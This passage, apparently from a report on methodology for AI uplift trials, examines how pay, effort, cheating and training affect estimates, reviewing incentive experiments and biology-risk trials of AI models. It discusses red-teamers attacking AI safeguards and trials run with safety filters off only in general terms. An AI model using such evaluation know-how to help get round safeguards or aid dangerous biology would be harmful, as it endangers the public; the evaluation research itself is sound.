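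The comparison with a business also supports critics who think volunteers understate what an attacker could do. Camerer and Hogarth point out that laboratory experiments measure the effect of pay while skill stays roughly fixed. Outside the laboratory, someone with a strong reason to succeed can take classes, ask for advice and practise. Angrist and Lavy studied rewards over a longer period by offering cash to pupils in randomly chosen Israeli schools if they passed the exams for their school-leaving certificate. The share of girls who earned the certificate rose substantially, partly because they spent more time preparing, while boys' results did not change. The girls who benefited already had a relatively good chance of passing.

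The Active Site trial banned study at home, so a bonus for success would have had little chance to work this way. Participants could still have learned in the laboratory, though, over a far longer period than in the experiments that Camerer and Hogarth reviewed. The usual finding that pay has no effect is therefore less likely to hold for that trial than for a red-teaming exercise lasting an afternoon.

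### Small payments and very large ones

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, found that a small reward might worsen performance. They gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 45 minutes to answer 50 questions from a university entrance test. Every student received 60 Israeli shekels (NIS) for attending. One group of 40 earned nothing more, and the others earned NIS 0.1, NIS 1 or NIS 3 for each correct answer.

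| Pay per correct answer | Average number correct | Students with fewer than 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (flat pay only) | 28.4 | 6 of 40 |
| NIS 0.1 | 23.1 | 11 of 40 |
| NIS 1 | 34.7 | 0 of 40 |
| NIS 3 | 34.1 | 0 of 40 |

The group on flat pay is the most useful comparison for a risk study. Its members averaged about six fewer correct answers than those paid NIS 1 per answer, and most of that gap came from six people who did very badly, four of whom got nothing right. Without those six, the flat-pay average rises to 33.1. Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that performance pay worked largely by getting people to try at all. Excluding the lowest scorers makes the comparison slightly unfair, since similar people in the NIS 1 group presumably tried and stayed in its average, but the result suggests that most people on flat pay worked almost as hard as they would have for more money.

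A few people who give up can still affect the result of a trial where participants either pass or fail. With a pass mark of 40 correct answers, eight of the 40 students on flat pay would have passed (20%), compared with 26 of the 80 who earned NIS 1 or NIS 3 an answer (about 33%). With so few people, chance could easily produce a gap of that size, but a real gap of 13 percentage points would be as large as the uplift many trials aim to detect.

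Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the comparison with teenagers collecting for charity from door to door. Thirty pairs who only heard a talk about the importance of the cause collected NIS 239 on average. Another 30 pairs who were also offered a 1% commission averaged NIS 154, and 30 pairs offered 10% averaged NIS 219. Dessi and Rustichini (2011) explain that one interpretation is that people treat the form of payment as a signal of what the activity is for. Someone who was happy to help a charity may feel less generous if a small commission makes the work seem like a badly paid job.

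The evidence that tiny payments worsen performance is fairly weak. In both experiments, the difference between no performance pay and the smallest payment had a p-value between 0.08 and 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence that entrance test scores were higher with a substantial payment than with a tiny one is much stronger (p = 0.0004). Few people seem to expect tiny payments to backfire. When Gneezy and Rustichini asked 53 other students to choose a payment for somebody taking the test, 46 gave up some of their own earnings to offer NIS 0.1 an answer.

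Scores also varied at least as much among students paid the same rate as between groups paid different rates. In a reanalysis quoted by Decision Science News, the median students of any two groups were at most 13 answers apart. Among students paid NIS 1 an answer, the gap between the lower and upper quartiles was also 13 answers. The best and worst students in the NIS 3 group were 34 answers apart.

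Very large rewards can worsen performance. In *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, a 2005 working paper published in a journal in 2009, Ariely, Gneezy, Loewenstein and Mazar asked 87 people in Madurai, India, to play games that tested memory, concentration and dexterity. Those who could win the most, about half a year's typical spending in their village, did worst. The same economists found that when the reward was large, students in the United States got worse at adding numbers but better at pressing two keys in turn as fast as possible. Pressure seems to interfere with thinking more than with simple exertion. Zviran, a company that summarises the paper on its website, therefore goes too far in concluding that higher pay does not improve performance and that very high pay damages it.

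A larger experiment in Kenya found that high stakes had little effect on performance, good or bad. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that tend to provoke well-known mistakes, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Some students had no money at stake, some had an ordinary laboratory payment, and some could earn 100 times as much, which was more than a month's income. The students took 40% longer over their answers at the highest stakes, so the money made them try harder, but their performance improved slightly or not at all. Camerer and Hogarth had predicted much the same in 1999, when they complained that critics kept blaming low stakes for mistakes, though no one had shown that higher stakes removed them.

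### Tests that do not count

An uplift trial that pays participants a flat fee probably has its closest everyday parallel in an ability test with no consequences for the test-taker. In both, the researcher wants to know the most a person can do, but the person has little to gain from doing their best. If people don't try, the researcher mistakes low effort for low ability.

Duckworth and colleagues (2011), in *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing*, combined randomised experiments on 2,008 people and found that rewards raised IQ scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, or nearly 10 IQ points. People who started with lower scores gained more. If this result holds, scores on unpaid tests greatly understate some people's ability, which would be a serious concern for any study with flat pay.

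Later experiments on adults found a much smaller effect. In *Effort impacts IQ test scores in a minor way* (2022), Bates and Gignac offered money for good scores in three randomised experiments with 1,201 people in total. The gain was about 0.17 standard deviations, or 2.5 IQ points, and was not statistically significant in any of the three. This smaller figure is the better starting point for estimates about adult volunteers. People who reported trying harder scored higher, but that is weak evidence that effort caused the scores, because people who find a test easy may also find it easier to keep trying.

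The effect of pay also depends on who takes the test. In *Measuring success in education*, Gneezy and colleagues (2019) gave school pupils in the United States and Shanghai a short mathematics test. Just before it began, some pupils learned that they would receive money and lose part of it for each question they did not answer correctly. They had no time to study, so any improvement had to come from effort during the test. The American pupils did considerably better with money at stake, while the Shanghai pupils did no better, apparently because they were already trying hard.

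Comparing the two groups without money would therefore have exaggerated the difference in their mathematical ability. Risk studies have the same problem when they compare novices with experts. A specialist may work hard for a flat fee because they care about a problem in their own field or about their reputation, while a student who signed up for the wage may not. Part of any gap between them would then come from motivation, even though the organiser paid both on the same terms.

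### Which parts of a risk study should respond to pay

None of these experiments involved making a biological agent or breaking an AI system's safeguards, so their implications for risk studies are inferred from how closely the tasks resemble each other.

Higher pay should improve searching, at least when participants know what they are looking for. Reading long documents, checking a list of possible faults and trying many small variations of a prompt all need attention more than insight, much like clerical work and recall. A bonus should get participants to search more, but it will help less if they cannot recognise a useful finding.

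Persistence should respond to pay too. The best evidence is that a handful of students in Haifa on flat pay gave up, while nobody paid NIS 1 or more per answer did. A moderate bonus would probably be enough to keep most people working, since much larger ones seldom added anything. It may achieve little among volunteers who already believe in the study's purpose. Red-teamers who join to make AI safer resemble the teenagers who collected as much for a good cause unpaid as they did for a 10% commission, and a token payment might even discourage them.

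Performance pay looks least promising for inventing new kinds of attack. *Creativity and Incentives* (Charness and Grieco, published online in 2018) compared "closed" creative tasks, in which people had to work within set constraints, with "open" tasks that left them free. Financial rewards improved creativity in the closed tasks but generally not in the open ones. Adapting a known technique to a particular safeguard is a fairly closed task, so a bonus may help a red-teamer do it. A red-teamer who has to think of an approach that nobody has tried is more like Glucksberg's participants without the clue. Prizes for speed could be harmful there, because they encourage people to persist with their first idea.

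The effect of pay on troubleshooting is harder to predict because troubleshooting requires both effort and skill. When an experiment fails, a motivated participant can repeat it, keep better notes and test one possible cause at a time, but someone who doesn't know the possible causes will mostly repeat the failure. Awasthi and Pratt's results suggest that a bonus would help the more able participants and make little difference to the rest. Over several weeks, a bonus might also encourage people to learn, if the study's rules allow it, and an AI system that explains each failure could speed up that learning. Camerer and Hogarth advise running experiments at more than one level of pay when the evidence for a type of task is mixed. An organiser could do this by randomly offering a bonus to half the participants in each arm of an uplift trial, which would directly measure the effect of pay on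 troubleshooting.

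## How effort and cheating change an uplift estimate

Participants who stop trying can make an uplift estimate too low or too high, because low effort reduces successes in both arms of a trial and uplift depends on the difference between the arms. A person in the control arm who loses interest will probably fail. A person in the AI arm who loses interest may also fail, but could instead succeed by copying the AI system's answer. Others in the AI arm may work hard but never open the AI system.

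### A worked example

The imaginary trial described earlier had a success rate of 20% in the control arm and 40% in the AI arm. Suppose those are the rates for people who work hard throughout and, in the AI arm, use the AI system. True uplift is then 20 percentage points, or a ratio of 2. If some participants behave differently, the trial will measure something else:

| Behaviour | Control arm | AI arm | Difference | Ratio |
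|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works, and the whole AI arm uses AI | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 2 |
| Half of each arm gives up and fails | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2 |
| Half of the AI arm works but ignores the AI system | 20% | 30% | 10 points | 1.5 |
| Half of each arm gives up, but those with AI copy its answer and succeed 30% of the time | 10% | 35% | 25 points | 3.5 |

When half of each arm gives up and fails, both success rates halve. The ratio stays at 2, but anyone who looks only at the difference will think the AI system half as useful as it is. The trial also becomes much less likely to detect any uplift at all. A standard formula for the number of people needed in each arm is

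*n* = 7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *c*(1 − *c*)] / (*a* − *c*)²

where *a* and *c* are the success rates in the AI arm and the control arm. The figure 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) with a two-sided test at the 5% level. For rates of 40% and 20%, *n* is about 79. For 20% and 10%, it is about 196. A trial with only 55 people in each arm would have roughly a 65% chance of detecting the 20-point difference and a 32% chance of detecting the 10-point one.

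People who ignore the AI system also reduce the difference to 10 points, but they lower the ratio too. They might distrust the system, find it slow or prefer a search engine. They are not lazy, and a bonus for success might not change their habits.

Copying has the opposite effect. If a share *g* of each arm gives up and copied answers succeed at a rate *s*, the trial measures (1 − *g*) × *U* + *g* × *s*, where *U* is the true uplift. This is higher than *U* whenever *s* is, however many people give up. In the worked example, copied answers only have to succeed more than 20% of the time. Low effort therefore tends to make trials understate the uplift from a weak model and overstate the uplift from a strong one.

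The effect of low effort also depends on the task. Participants who lose interest can finish a written task in seconds by copying an answer, but they can't complete a laboratory procedure that way, so they are more likely to fail it whichever arm of the trial they are in.

Whether the 25 points in the last row are an error also depends on the threat actor. A determined attacker would work hard with or without AI, so the trial understates what he could do unaided and overstates the uplift from AI. A half-hearted attacker might drop the plan if he had no AI system to do the thinking. For him, AI raises the chance of success from zero to 30%, which is real uplift.

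### What happens when accuracy pays

Several recent experiments suggest that people often copy an AI system's answers when they have little to gain from being right. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), participants without a bonus accepted the AI system's suggestion without attempting the problem 50.5% of the time. Under two different bonus schemes, this fell to 13.0% and 19.9%. But participants offered bonuses also accepted fewer suggestions on the problems where the AI system was better than people. The bonuses moved some participants from copying the tool to ignoring it, so paying a bonus could turn an overestimate of uplift into an underestimate.

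The closest thing to an uplift trial with randomised pay comes from psychology. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave online participants short reasoning puzzles that each had an intuitive but wrong answer. On most of the puzzles, participants could consult an AI chatbot, which the researchers had set up to be right on some and wrong on others. In one experiment, they randomly assigned 450 people to two groups. One group earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The other group received neither a bonus nor feedback.

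| Puzzles answered correctly | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No AI available | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| AI available and right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| All puzzles with AI available | 49.6% | 63.3% |

The bonus and feedback improved every score, but the unaided score most, so the gain from an AI system that was right fell from 26 points to 17. Across all the puzzles with AI available, the gain fell from 7 points to slightly below zero. If this had been an uplift trial, the organiser would have reported modest uplift in the unpaid group and none in the paid one.

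The unaided scores are imprecise because each person did only one puzzle without AI. If the four scores are independent, the nine-point fall in the gain from accurate AI has a standard error of about five points, so chance could explain it. Feedback may also have caused much of the change, because it showed people when the chatbot had misled them. Among people who opened the chatbot when it was wrong, the share who rejected its answer rose from 20% to 42%. Unlike the participants in *When Thinking Pays Off*, they also became slightly more likely to accept its answer when it was right. A bonus alone might not have taught them to tell right answers from wrong ones.

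Unlike a shortage of motivation, a shortage of time barely changed the gain from AI in another experiment by Shaw and Nave. They gave some of 485 people only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The limit lowered the unaided score from 46.9% to 32.6% and the score with AI from 51.9% to 38.9%, so the gain was 5 points without the limit and 6 with it.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a bonus on a more realistic task at Google DeepMind. They asked online workers to check whether sentences written by an AI system were accurate, and analysed the ones that an automatic fact-checker was unsure about. Workers could double their hourly pay by completing at least six ratings and getting 80% of them right. Without help, accuracy was 67.3% with no bonus and 68.9% with one. When the fact-checker supplied search results and selected evidence, accuracy was 73.3% with no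 bonus and 72.4% with one. The benefit of assistance was therefore 6.0 percentage points without the bonus and 3.5 with it, but the bonus had no statistically significant effect on accuracy in either the assisted or the unassisted group. The assisted workers with a bonus also did the task a week later than the others, so the comparison was not cleanly randomised.

That bonus may have achieved so little because the researchers had already told every worker why fact-checking mattered and asked them to put quality before quantity. The 80% target was also well above the average score, and some workers may have thought they couldn't reach it. An earlier set of experiments, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), also varied a bonus, and Jain and colleagues cite it as evidence that people over-rely on AI less when good performance earns more money.

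In both experiments that allow a comparison, measured uplift was smaller when pay depended on accuracy, as it was in Ashton's bond-rating experiment decades earlier. These results count against critics who expect better-motivated volunteers to reveal more danger. But the experiments used short tasks with a right answer that people could copy. None resembles eight weeks in a laboratory, where a motivated person might ask the AI system more questions and learn from the replies.

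### Tasks that are too hard or too easy

Part of the fall in uplift may come from a ceiling effect. When nearly everybody succeeds without AI, there is little left for AI to improve. In the Shaw and Nave experiment, people with no bonus failed 57.6% of puzzles unaided, and accurate AI removed 45% of those failures. People with a bonus and feedback failed 35.8% unaided, and accurate AI removed 47%. AI removed about the same share of failures in both groups, but the uplift in percentage points was smaller in the group with the bonus and feedback because that group had fewer failures to remove.

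A floor effect is the reverse problem. The task is so hard that almost nobody succeeds in either arm, and a real benefit from AI hardly shows. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, provide examples of both. They took questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test for AI models, and had online workers answer some alone and others with a chatbot. These were the results in mathematics for GPT-4o, the stronger of their two models, when workers could go straight to the chatbot:

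| Mathematics questions | Worker alone | Worker with GPT-4o | Difference | Ratio | Share of failures removed | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 78% | 92% | 14 points | 1.2 | 64% | 99% |
| High school | 41% | 70% | 29 points | 1.7 | 49% | 85% |
| College | 28% | 52% | 24 points | 1.9 | 33% | 73% |

GPT-4o looks most useful on high school questions if uplift is measured as a difference, on college questions if it is a ratio, and on elementary questions if it is the share of failures removed. On the elementary questions, scores could rise by at most 22 points. On the college questions, workers alone scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so participants in a control arm would score about the same on such questions whether or not they tried.

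The college questions also encouraged copying. In their pilots, Chang and colleagues noticed that most people found these questions too difficult and tended to accept the model's first answer without much discussion. The researchers stopped workers from pasting in the question because they wanted to simulate someone who has a question in mind but not in writing. Pasting would probably have raised scores, since GPT-4o scored 73% when given the full question, while workers using it scored 52%. If the same workers had simply pasted in the questions and copied the answers, they might have appeared to gain almost twice as much from AI with less effort.

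In a trial of a dangerous capability, scores are more likely to cluster near zero than near the maximum. If 2% of the control arm and 4% of the AI arm succeed, the AI arm's success rate is still double the control arm's, but the sample-size formula requires about 1,140 people in each arm. Success rates of 96% and 98% would require the same number, and the ratio between them would be only 1.02. The Beam trial, in which 17 of 20 participants scored zero, had no realistic chance of detecting a modest difference. Some of the practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommend scoring each step of a long task separately, so that a participant who completes four steps out of ten scores higher than one who never started. Partial scores also show organisers where people stopped.

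Training participants for longer may reduce the uplift a trial measures, even if the AI system stays the same. Jain and colleagues found that search results and evidence helped their workers check facts at first, but stopped helping as the workers became more practised. Assistance that gave workers the AI system's own verdict began to make them worse at the task.

### When the wrong people use AI

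The difference between the AI arm and the control arm measures the full effect of using AI only if everyone in the AI arm uses it and nobody in the control arm does. In practice, some people in the AI arm will ignore it, and some in the control arm may use it secretly. A short derivation shows how much this changes the estimate.

Let *c* be the success rate without AI and *U* the number of points that using AI adds. If a share *p* of the AI arm uses AI, that arm's success rate is *c* + *pU*. If a share *q* of the control arm uses it, the control arm's rate is *c* + *qU*. Subtracting one from the other gives

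measured effect = (*p* − *q*) × *U*

so the trial dilutes the true effect by the difference in use between the arms. If 80% of the AI arm and 10% of the control arm use AI, a true effect of 20 points produces success rates of 36% and 22%, and the trial measures 14 points. The row of the first table in which half of the AI arm ignores the system is the same calculation with *p* at 50% and *q* at zero.

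An organiser who knows both shares can divide 14 by 0.7 to recover the 20 points. The division increases the margin of error by the same factor, so it doesn't restore the lost precision. The trial would need about 161 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the diluted effect, roughly twice as many as before.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Random assignment has made the arms alike, so *c* is the same in both.
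- AI adds the same number of points, on average, for users in both arms.
- Being in an arm affects results only through the use of AI. People in the control arm don't try less because they feel they drew the short straw.
- Use is all or nothing, so a participant who asks one question counts as a user just like one who asks a hundred.
- Participants don't pass on what they learned from AI to people who never opened it.

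Real trials can violate all of these assumptions. Participants who cheat in the control arm may be unusually resourceful and get more out of AI than the average participant. They may also use a different system from the AI arm. Suppose the AI arm has an older model that adds 20 points, while 10% of the control arm secretly uses a newer one that adds 40. The control arm's success rate rises to 24%, and cheating hides twice as much uplift as the formula predicts.

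If the threat actor would also ignore the AI system much of the time, a trial in which 20% of the AI arm ignored it may be realistic, and the diluted figure of 16 points would be a fair estimate of what access adds. Cheating in the control arm can't be justified this way, because that arm is supposed to represent people without AI, and cheating there always makes a helpful system look less helpful.

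### Why a bonus tempts the control arm

Besides contamination, a trial can have what Paskov and colleagues call spillovers, where AI influences the control arm indirectly through conversation or shared methods. Spillovers are most likely where participants know each other, as in a class or a laboratory. One interviewee, Expert A, said that a patient in the control group of a drug trial probably can't get the drug, whereas anyone with an internet connection can get a chatbot.

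Performance pay makes the cheating problem worse. Paskov and colleagues point out that incentives mimic a real user's motivation but may also give the control arm a reason to cheat. Participants on flat pay gain only an easier task by breaking the rules. If success earns a large bonus, an honest participant in the control arm may earn less than one who cheats.

In the worked example, suppose that under flat pay a share *g* of each arm gives up and fails, and nobody cheats. The trial then measures an uplift of (1 − *g*) × 20 points. If a bonus persuades everyone to work but also leads a share *x* of the control arm to use AI, the trial measures (1 − *x*) × 20 points. The bonus therefore gives a better estimate of the difference between the arms as long as *x* is smaller than *g*. In Gneezy and Rustichini's experiment in Haifa, six of the 40 students on flat pay (15%) did very badly. If 15%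 of each arm gave up in a risk trial, a bonus would make the estimate worse once more than 15% of the control arm cheated. The bonus looks worse when the trial estimates the ratio between the arms, since giving up leaves the ratio at 2 while 15% cheating lowers it to about 1.7.

Chang and colleagues worried about this when they planned their study. In a first pilot, they paid 100 people $5 each for completing the task. In a second, they paid 60 people the same $5 plus a bonus of $0.10 for each correct answer, up to $1.30. To discourage cheating, they repeatedly made workers agree not to use outside tools and warned them that getting caught could affect their pay.

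The researchers compared average accuracy in the two pilots across 27 combinations of question difficulty, model and way of answering. Accuracy was higher with the bonus in 19 of them, and about 3 points higher overall. Conversations with the chatbot were also slightly longer. Because the increase in accuracy was small, the researchers thought people were trying a little harder, not looking up answers. In 63 of the 66 cases where someone replaced a wrong answer with a right one after using the chatbot, the new answer matched the chatbot's, so the person had probably not looked it up elsewhere.

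The pilots are weak evidence about pay. Chang and colleagues recruited the two groups separately and did not randomise the bonus. If the 27 comparisons were independent, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 5% of the time, but they were not, because the same people contributed to several. The 3-point figure shows that the results don't depend heavily on a small bonus, but it combines answers given with and without AI, so it doesn't show whether the bonus changed uplift. The check on changed answers would also not reveal cheating on the unaided questions, which correspond to a control arm.

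### Keeping AI out of the control arm

The practitioners in Paskov and colleagues' study suggested several remedies, based on experience rather than measured success rates. The most direct is to control the equipment, by giving participants restricted laptops or blocking AI websites on the network. This works best when participants stay in one building for a few hours. They can still use a phone in the toilet or a chatbot at home, and a list of blocked sites goes out of date as companies add AI to search engines and office software. Holding the arms' sessions at different times, or recruiting people who don't know each other, should reduce spillovers but doesn't prevent private AI use.

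Organisers can also monitor the control arm and remove people who break the rules, but the remaining participants are then no longer a random sample, which can bias the estimate. Suppose that 20% of the whole control arm would have succeeded without AI and that 40% succeed with it, a true uplift of 20 points. If the 10% of the control arm who cheat are able, ambitious people, half of whom would have succeeded without AI, then the honest participants' success rate is about 17%. Removing the cheats raises measured uplift to about 23 points. If the cheats would all have failed without AI, removing them would lower measured uplift to about 18 points.

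Monitoring may also change how people use AI when it is allowed. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), researchers told some participants that a member of the team would review their use of AI. Pay depended only on performance, on the same terms for everyone, but these participants followed the AI system's recommendation less often than the comparison group (6.9 points below its 79%) and got fewer answers right. They seem to have given up money to avoid looking dependent on AI. If an organiser openly monitors both arms of a trial, participants in the AI arm may use AI less. The same proportional fall in the earlier example would reduce use in the AI arm from 80% to 73%, and measured uplift from 14 points to less than 13.

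A gentler option is an amnesty, which lets participants admit after the trial that they broke the rules, without losing anything, so that the organiser can exclude their data. This relies on participants being honest, and those who won a bonus by cheating have a reason to keep quiet unless they are sure they can keep the money. Announcing the amnesty in advance would make cheating less risky for participants. Excluding everyone who confesses also has the same statistical drawback as removing people who get caught.

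The confessions may be more useful as an estimate of *q*, the share of the control arm that used AI. The organiser can then keep everyone in the analysis and correct the result with the dilution formula. The corrected result can still be roughly right if some cheaters don't confess. If 10% of the control arm cheated but only half confessed, the organiser would divide 14 points by 0.75 and get about 19, close to the true 20. The share of the AI arm that used AI is easier to establish, because the system's logs record who used it and how much.

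Several interviewees preferred to design pay that encourages participants to follow the rules, rather than rely on detecting cheating. Paskov and colleagues don't describe a particular scheme. One possibility is to pay the bonus only if the participant can explain in an interview how they reached the result. That would be harder for someone who had copied it, though a good chatbot could help them prepare.

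### How rarely researchers vary pay

Organisers have little direct evidence to help them choose between flat pay and a bonus, even in the larger field of research on how people make decisions with AI. Of the 97 papers in *Incentive-Tuning*, which covers research with online workers up to November 2023, 83 mention base pay, 52 mention a bonus and eight don't describe payment. The review reports that 41 papers describe base pay alone, but its other counts imply 36, since 47 of the 83 papers with base pay also mention a bonus. Flat pay would then account for about two-fifths of the papers that describe payment, rather than nearly half.

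Most researchers set the amounts by rule of thumb, and only 12 papers discuss how incentives might have affected the results. Only five discuss how the researchers explained the payment scheme to participants, so readers often can't tell whether a bonus met Smith's condition of salience. Few studies deliberately varied pay. One found that rewards changed how much people over-relied on AI, while another found that the amount at stake had no effect on their trust in a model. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the studies used different tasks and measures.

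*Incentive-Tuning* also considers a bonus to discourage copying, paid when participants are right and the AI system is wrong. This would give them a reason to check its answers. The review advises against the bonus in studies of how people naturally rely on AI, because it would change the behaviour being studied. The bonus might still be reasonable in an uplift trial meant to represent a careful attacker, but the organiser would need tasks on which they know in advance where the AI system goes wrong.

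A search found no uplift trial on AI risk that randomly assigned participants' pay, though developers may have run one privately. Such a trial would need many participants. Suppose that with flat pay, 10% of people succeed without AI and 20% with it, and that a bonus raises those rates to 20% and 40%, as in the first two rows of the worked example. The bonus then raises uplift from 10 percentage points to 20. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change, a trial would need about 510 people in each of four groups, or roughly 2,040 in all. The median trial in Paskov and colleagues' study had 110. A smaller trial could still randomise pay and measure how it affects the time people spend, how many questions they ask the AI system, and how often they copy its replies. Those effects can be large enough to detect with far fewer people, and they would show which row of the table the trial most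 resembles.

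## Biology trials compared by participants, pay, training and time

No biology trial seems to have randomly varied participants' pay, training or working time. Estimating their effects therefore requires comparing separate trials, which also used different tasks, AI systems and scoring. Four research teams have published enough detail for a comparison. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with biologists and students. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Active Site ran the eight-week laboratory trial. The data company Scale AI worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, on the trial in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*.

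| Trial | Participants and expertise | Pay | AI training | Time | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50 biologists with doctorates; 50 people with at least one university biology course | Paid; form and amount not disclosed | Session on prompting and common AI errors, with practice | One session of up to 5 hours; median about 3 | Accuracy of written answers, from 1 to 10 | AI added 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students; not significant |
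| Romero-Severson and colleagues (Los Alamos) | 10 employees with no laboratory experience | Not disclosed | No course described; specialists helped people who got stuck | About 3 days an attempt; two attempts | Finishing a laboratory procedure at the first attempt | 3 of 5 with AI, 1 of 5 without |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Scale AI and SecureBio) | 57 biology novices, 47 of them with a science or engineering background | $28 an hour for written tasks, $50 for coding; no bonus mentioned | No course described; some had experience of prompting | From 1.5 to 13 hours a task | Accuracy on computer-based biology problems | Over 17% with AI, about 5% without |
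| Hong and colleagues (Active Site) | 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates | Hourly wage and completion bonus; amounts not disclosed | 4 hours for both arms | 39 sessions of 4 hours over 8 weeks | Finishing three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |

None of the four teams seems to have paid participants more for better results. Most of the information in the pay column is missing, and only Scale AI and SecureBio give an hourly rate.

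### Planning on paper

In the early trials, participants wrote plans but did not carry them out. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had teams of experts, students and novices plan hypothetical attacks, some using an AI system and others only the internet. Plans made with one AI model scored slightly lower than those made without AI, and plans made with another scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. RAND used public versions of the models, which often refused to help, so the results reflect the models' safeguards as well as their knowledge.

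OpenAI tested individuals instead of teams. It randomly gave half of its 50 biologists and half of its 50 students GPT-4 and internet access, while the rest had only the internet. Everyone answered five written questions, and the graders did not know who had used AI. Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than biologists without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. For completeness, the differences were 0.82 and 0.41 points. The scoring may explain some of the gain in completeness, because AI systems write long answers, while people who search the internet don't always write down every detail they find.

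None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. OpenAI notes that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure. The trial was small for its purpose. With 25 people in each arm, it had an 80% chance, by the standard formula, of detecting a difference only if that difference was at least 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large effect.

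OpenAI limited the sessions to five hours for security reasons and acknowledges that an attacker would have longer. Only two of the 100 participants ran out of time, and the median participant finished in about three hours. More time might still have helped, since participants may have stopped early if they were on flat pay. OpenAI mentions the cost of paying them but doesn't say whether pay depended on their scores.

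The trial is out of date as an estimate of current risk because it used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, without web browsing or data-analysis tools, and much stronger models have since replaced it. OpenAI also stressed that good written answers do not mean a person could do the work in a laboratory.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The Active Site trial tested the practical work directly. Hong and colleagues gave participants goals but no instructions. Participants had to work out how to do each task, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work without human help. They could make as many attempts as they liked. The AI arm could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off, so refusals are less likely to explain a poor result than in RAND's exercise.

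Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people in the AI arm completed it, compared with five of the 76 in the control arm. The AI arm's success rate was 0.79 times the control arm's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with the AI system cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

The AI arm had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a Bayesian model with weak starting assumptions. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate for a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was about 86%. The researchers added this analysis after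 seeing how few people finished the tasks, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of the 22, a larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm got that far. These comparisons are weaker evidence than 22 independent ones would be, because the same people appear in every count and nobody can reach a late step without passing the earlier ones. They still suggest that AI helped novices to get started and make progress, even if few finished.

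The low success rates left the trial with little statistical power. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete the core sequence, while specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Given the control arm's actual rate, the researchers calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, a trial would need about 318 people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

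### Attendance, cheating and use of AI at Active Site

Of the 153 participants, 128 (84%) attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 64 in each arm, so poor attendance does not explain the result. The completion bonus may have helped keep people in the study, but there was no comparison group without a bonus to test this. Because almost equal numbers left each arm, dropouts probably did not distort the comparison much.

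The cell-growing task shows how low effort changes an uplift estimate in a real trial. Among all participants, the arms differed by 13.5 percentage points, with a ratio of 1.25. Among the 128 who attended regularly, they differed by 17.2 points (79.7% against 62.5%), with a ratio of 1.28. Including people who mostly stayed away reduced the difference but barely changed the ratio, as in the earlier worked example where half of each arm gives up.

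If participants told the truth, cheating cannot explain much either. Four people in the control arm admitted to using AI, each in no more than a quarter of their sessions, and leaving them out did not change any conclusion. Two people in the AI arm withdrew before using it. Even if the four had used AI as much as the AI arm did, about 97% of the AI arm and 5% of the control arm would have used it, so the measured difference would still have been about 92% of the full effect.

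People in the AI arm averaged 23 prompts a day, but their total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). About 40% never uploaded an image to the OpenAI or Google systems, and Hong and colleagues could not count uploads to Claude. Sharing images might have helped them, since a novice may find it hard to describe in words what is wrong with a dish of cells.

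Heavier AI users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task for which the researchers checked this. This is weak evidence that more practice with AI would not have helped. The estimated odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so the benefit could still be large. Participants also chose how much to use AI, and if those who were struggling asked the most questions, heavy use would appear less helpful than it was.

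### Larger gains at a computer

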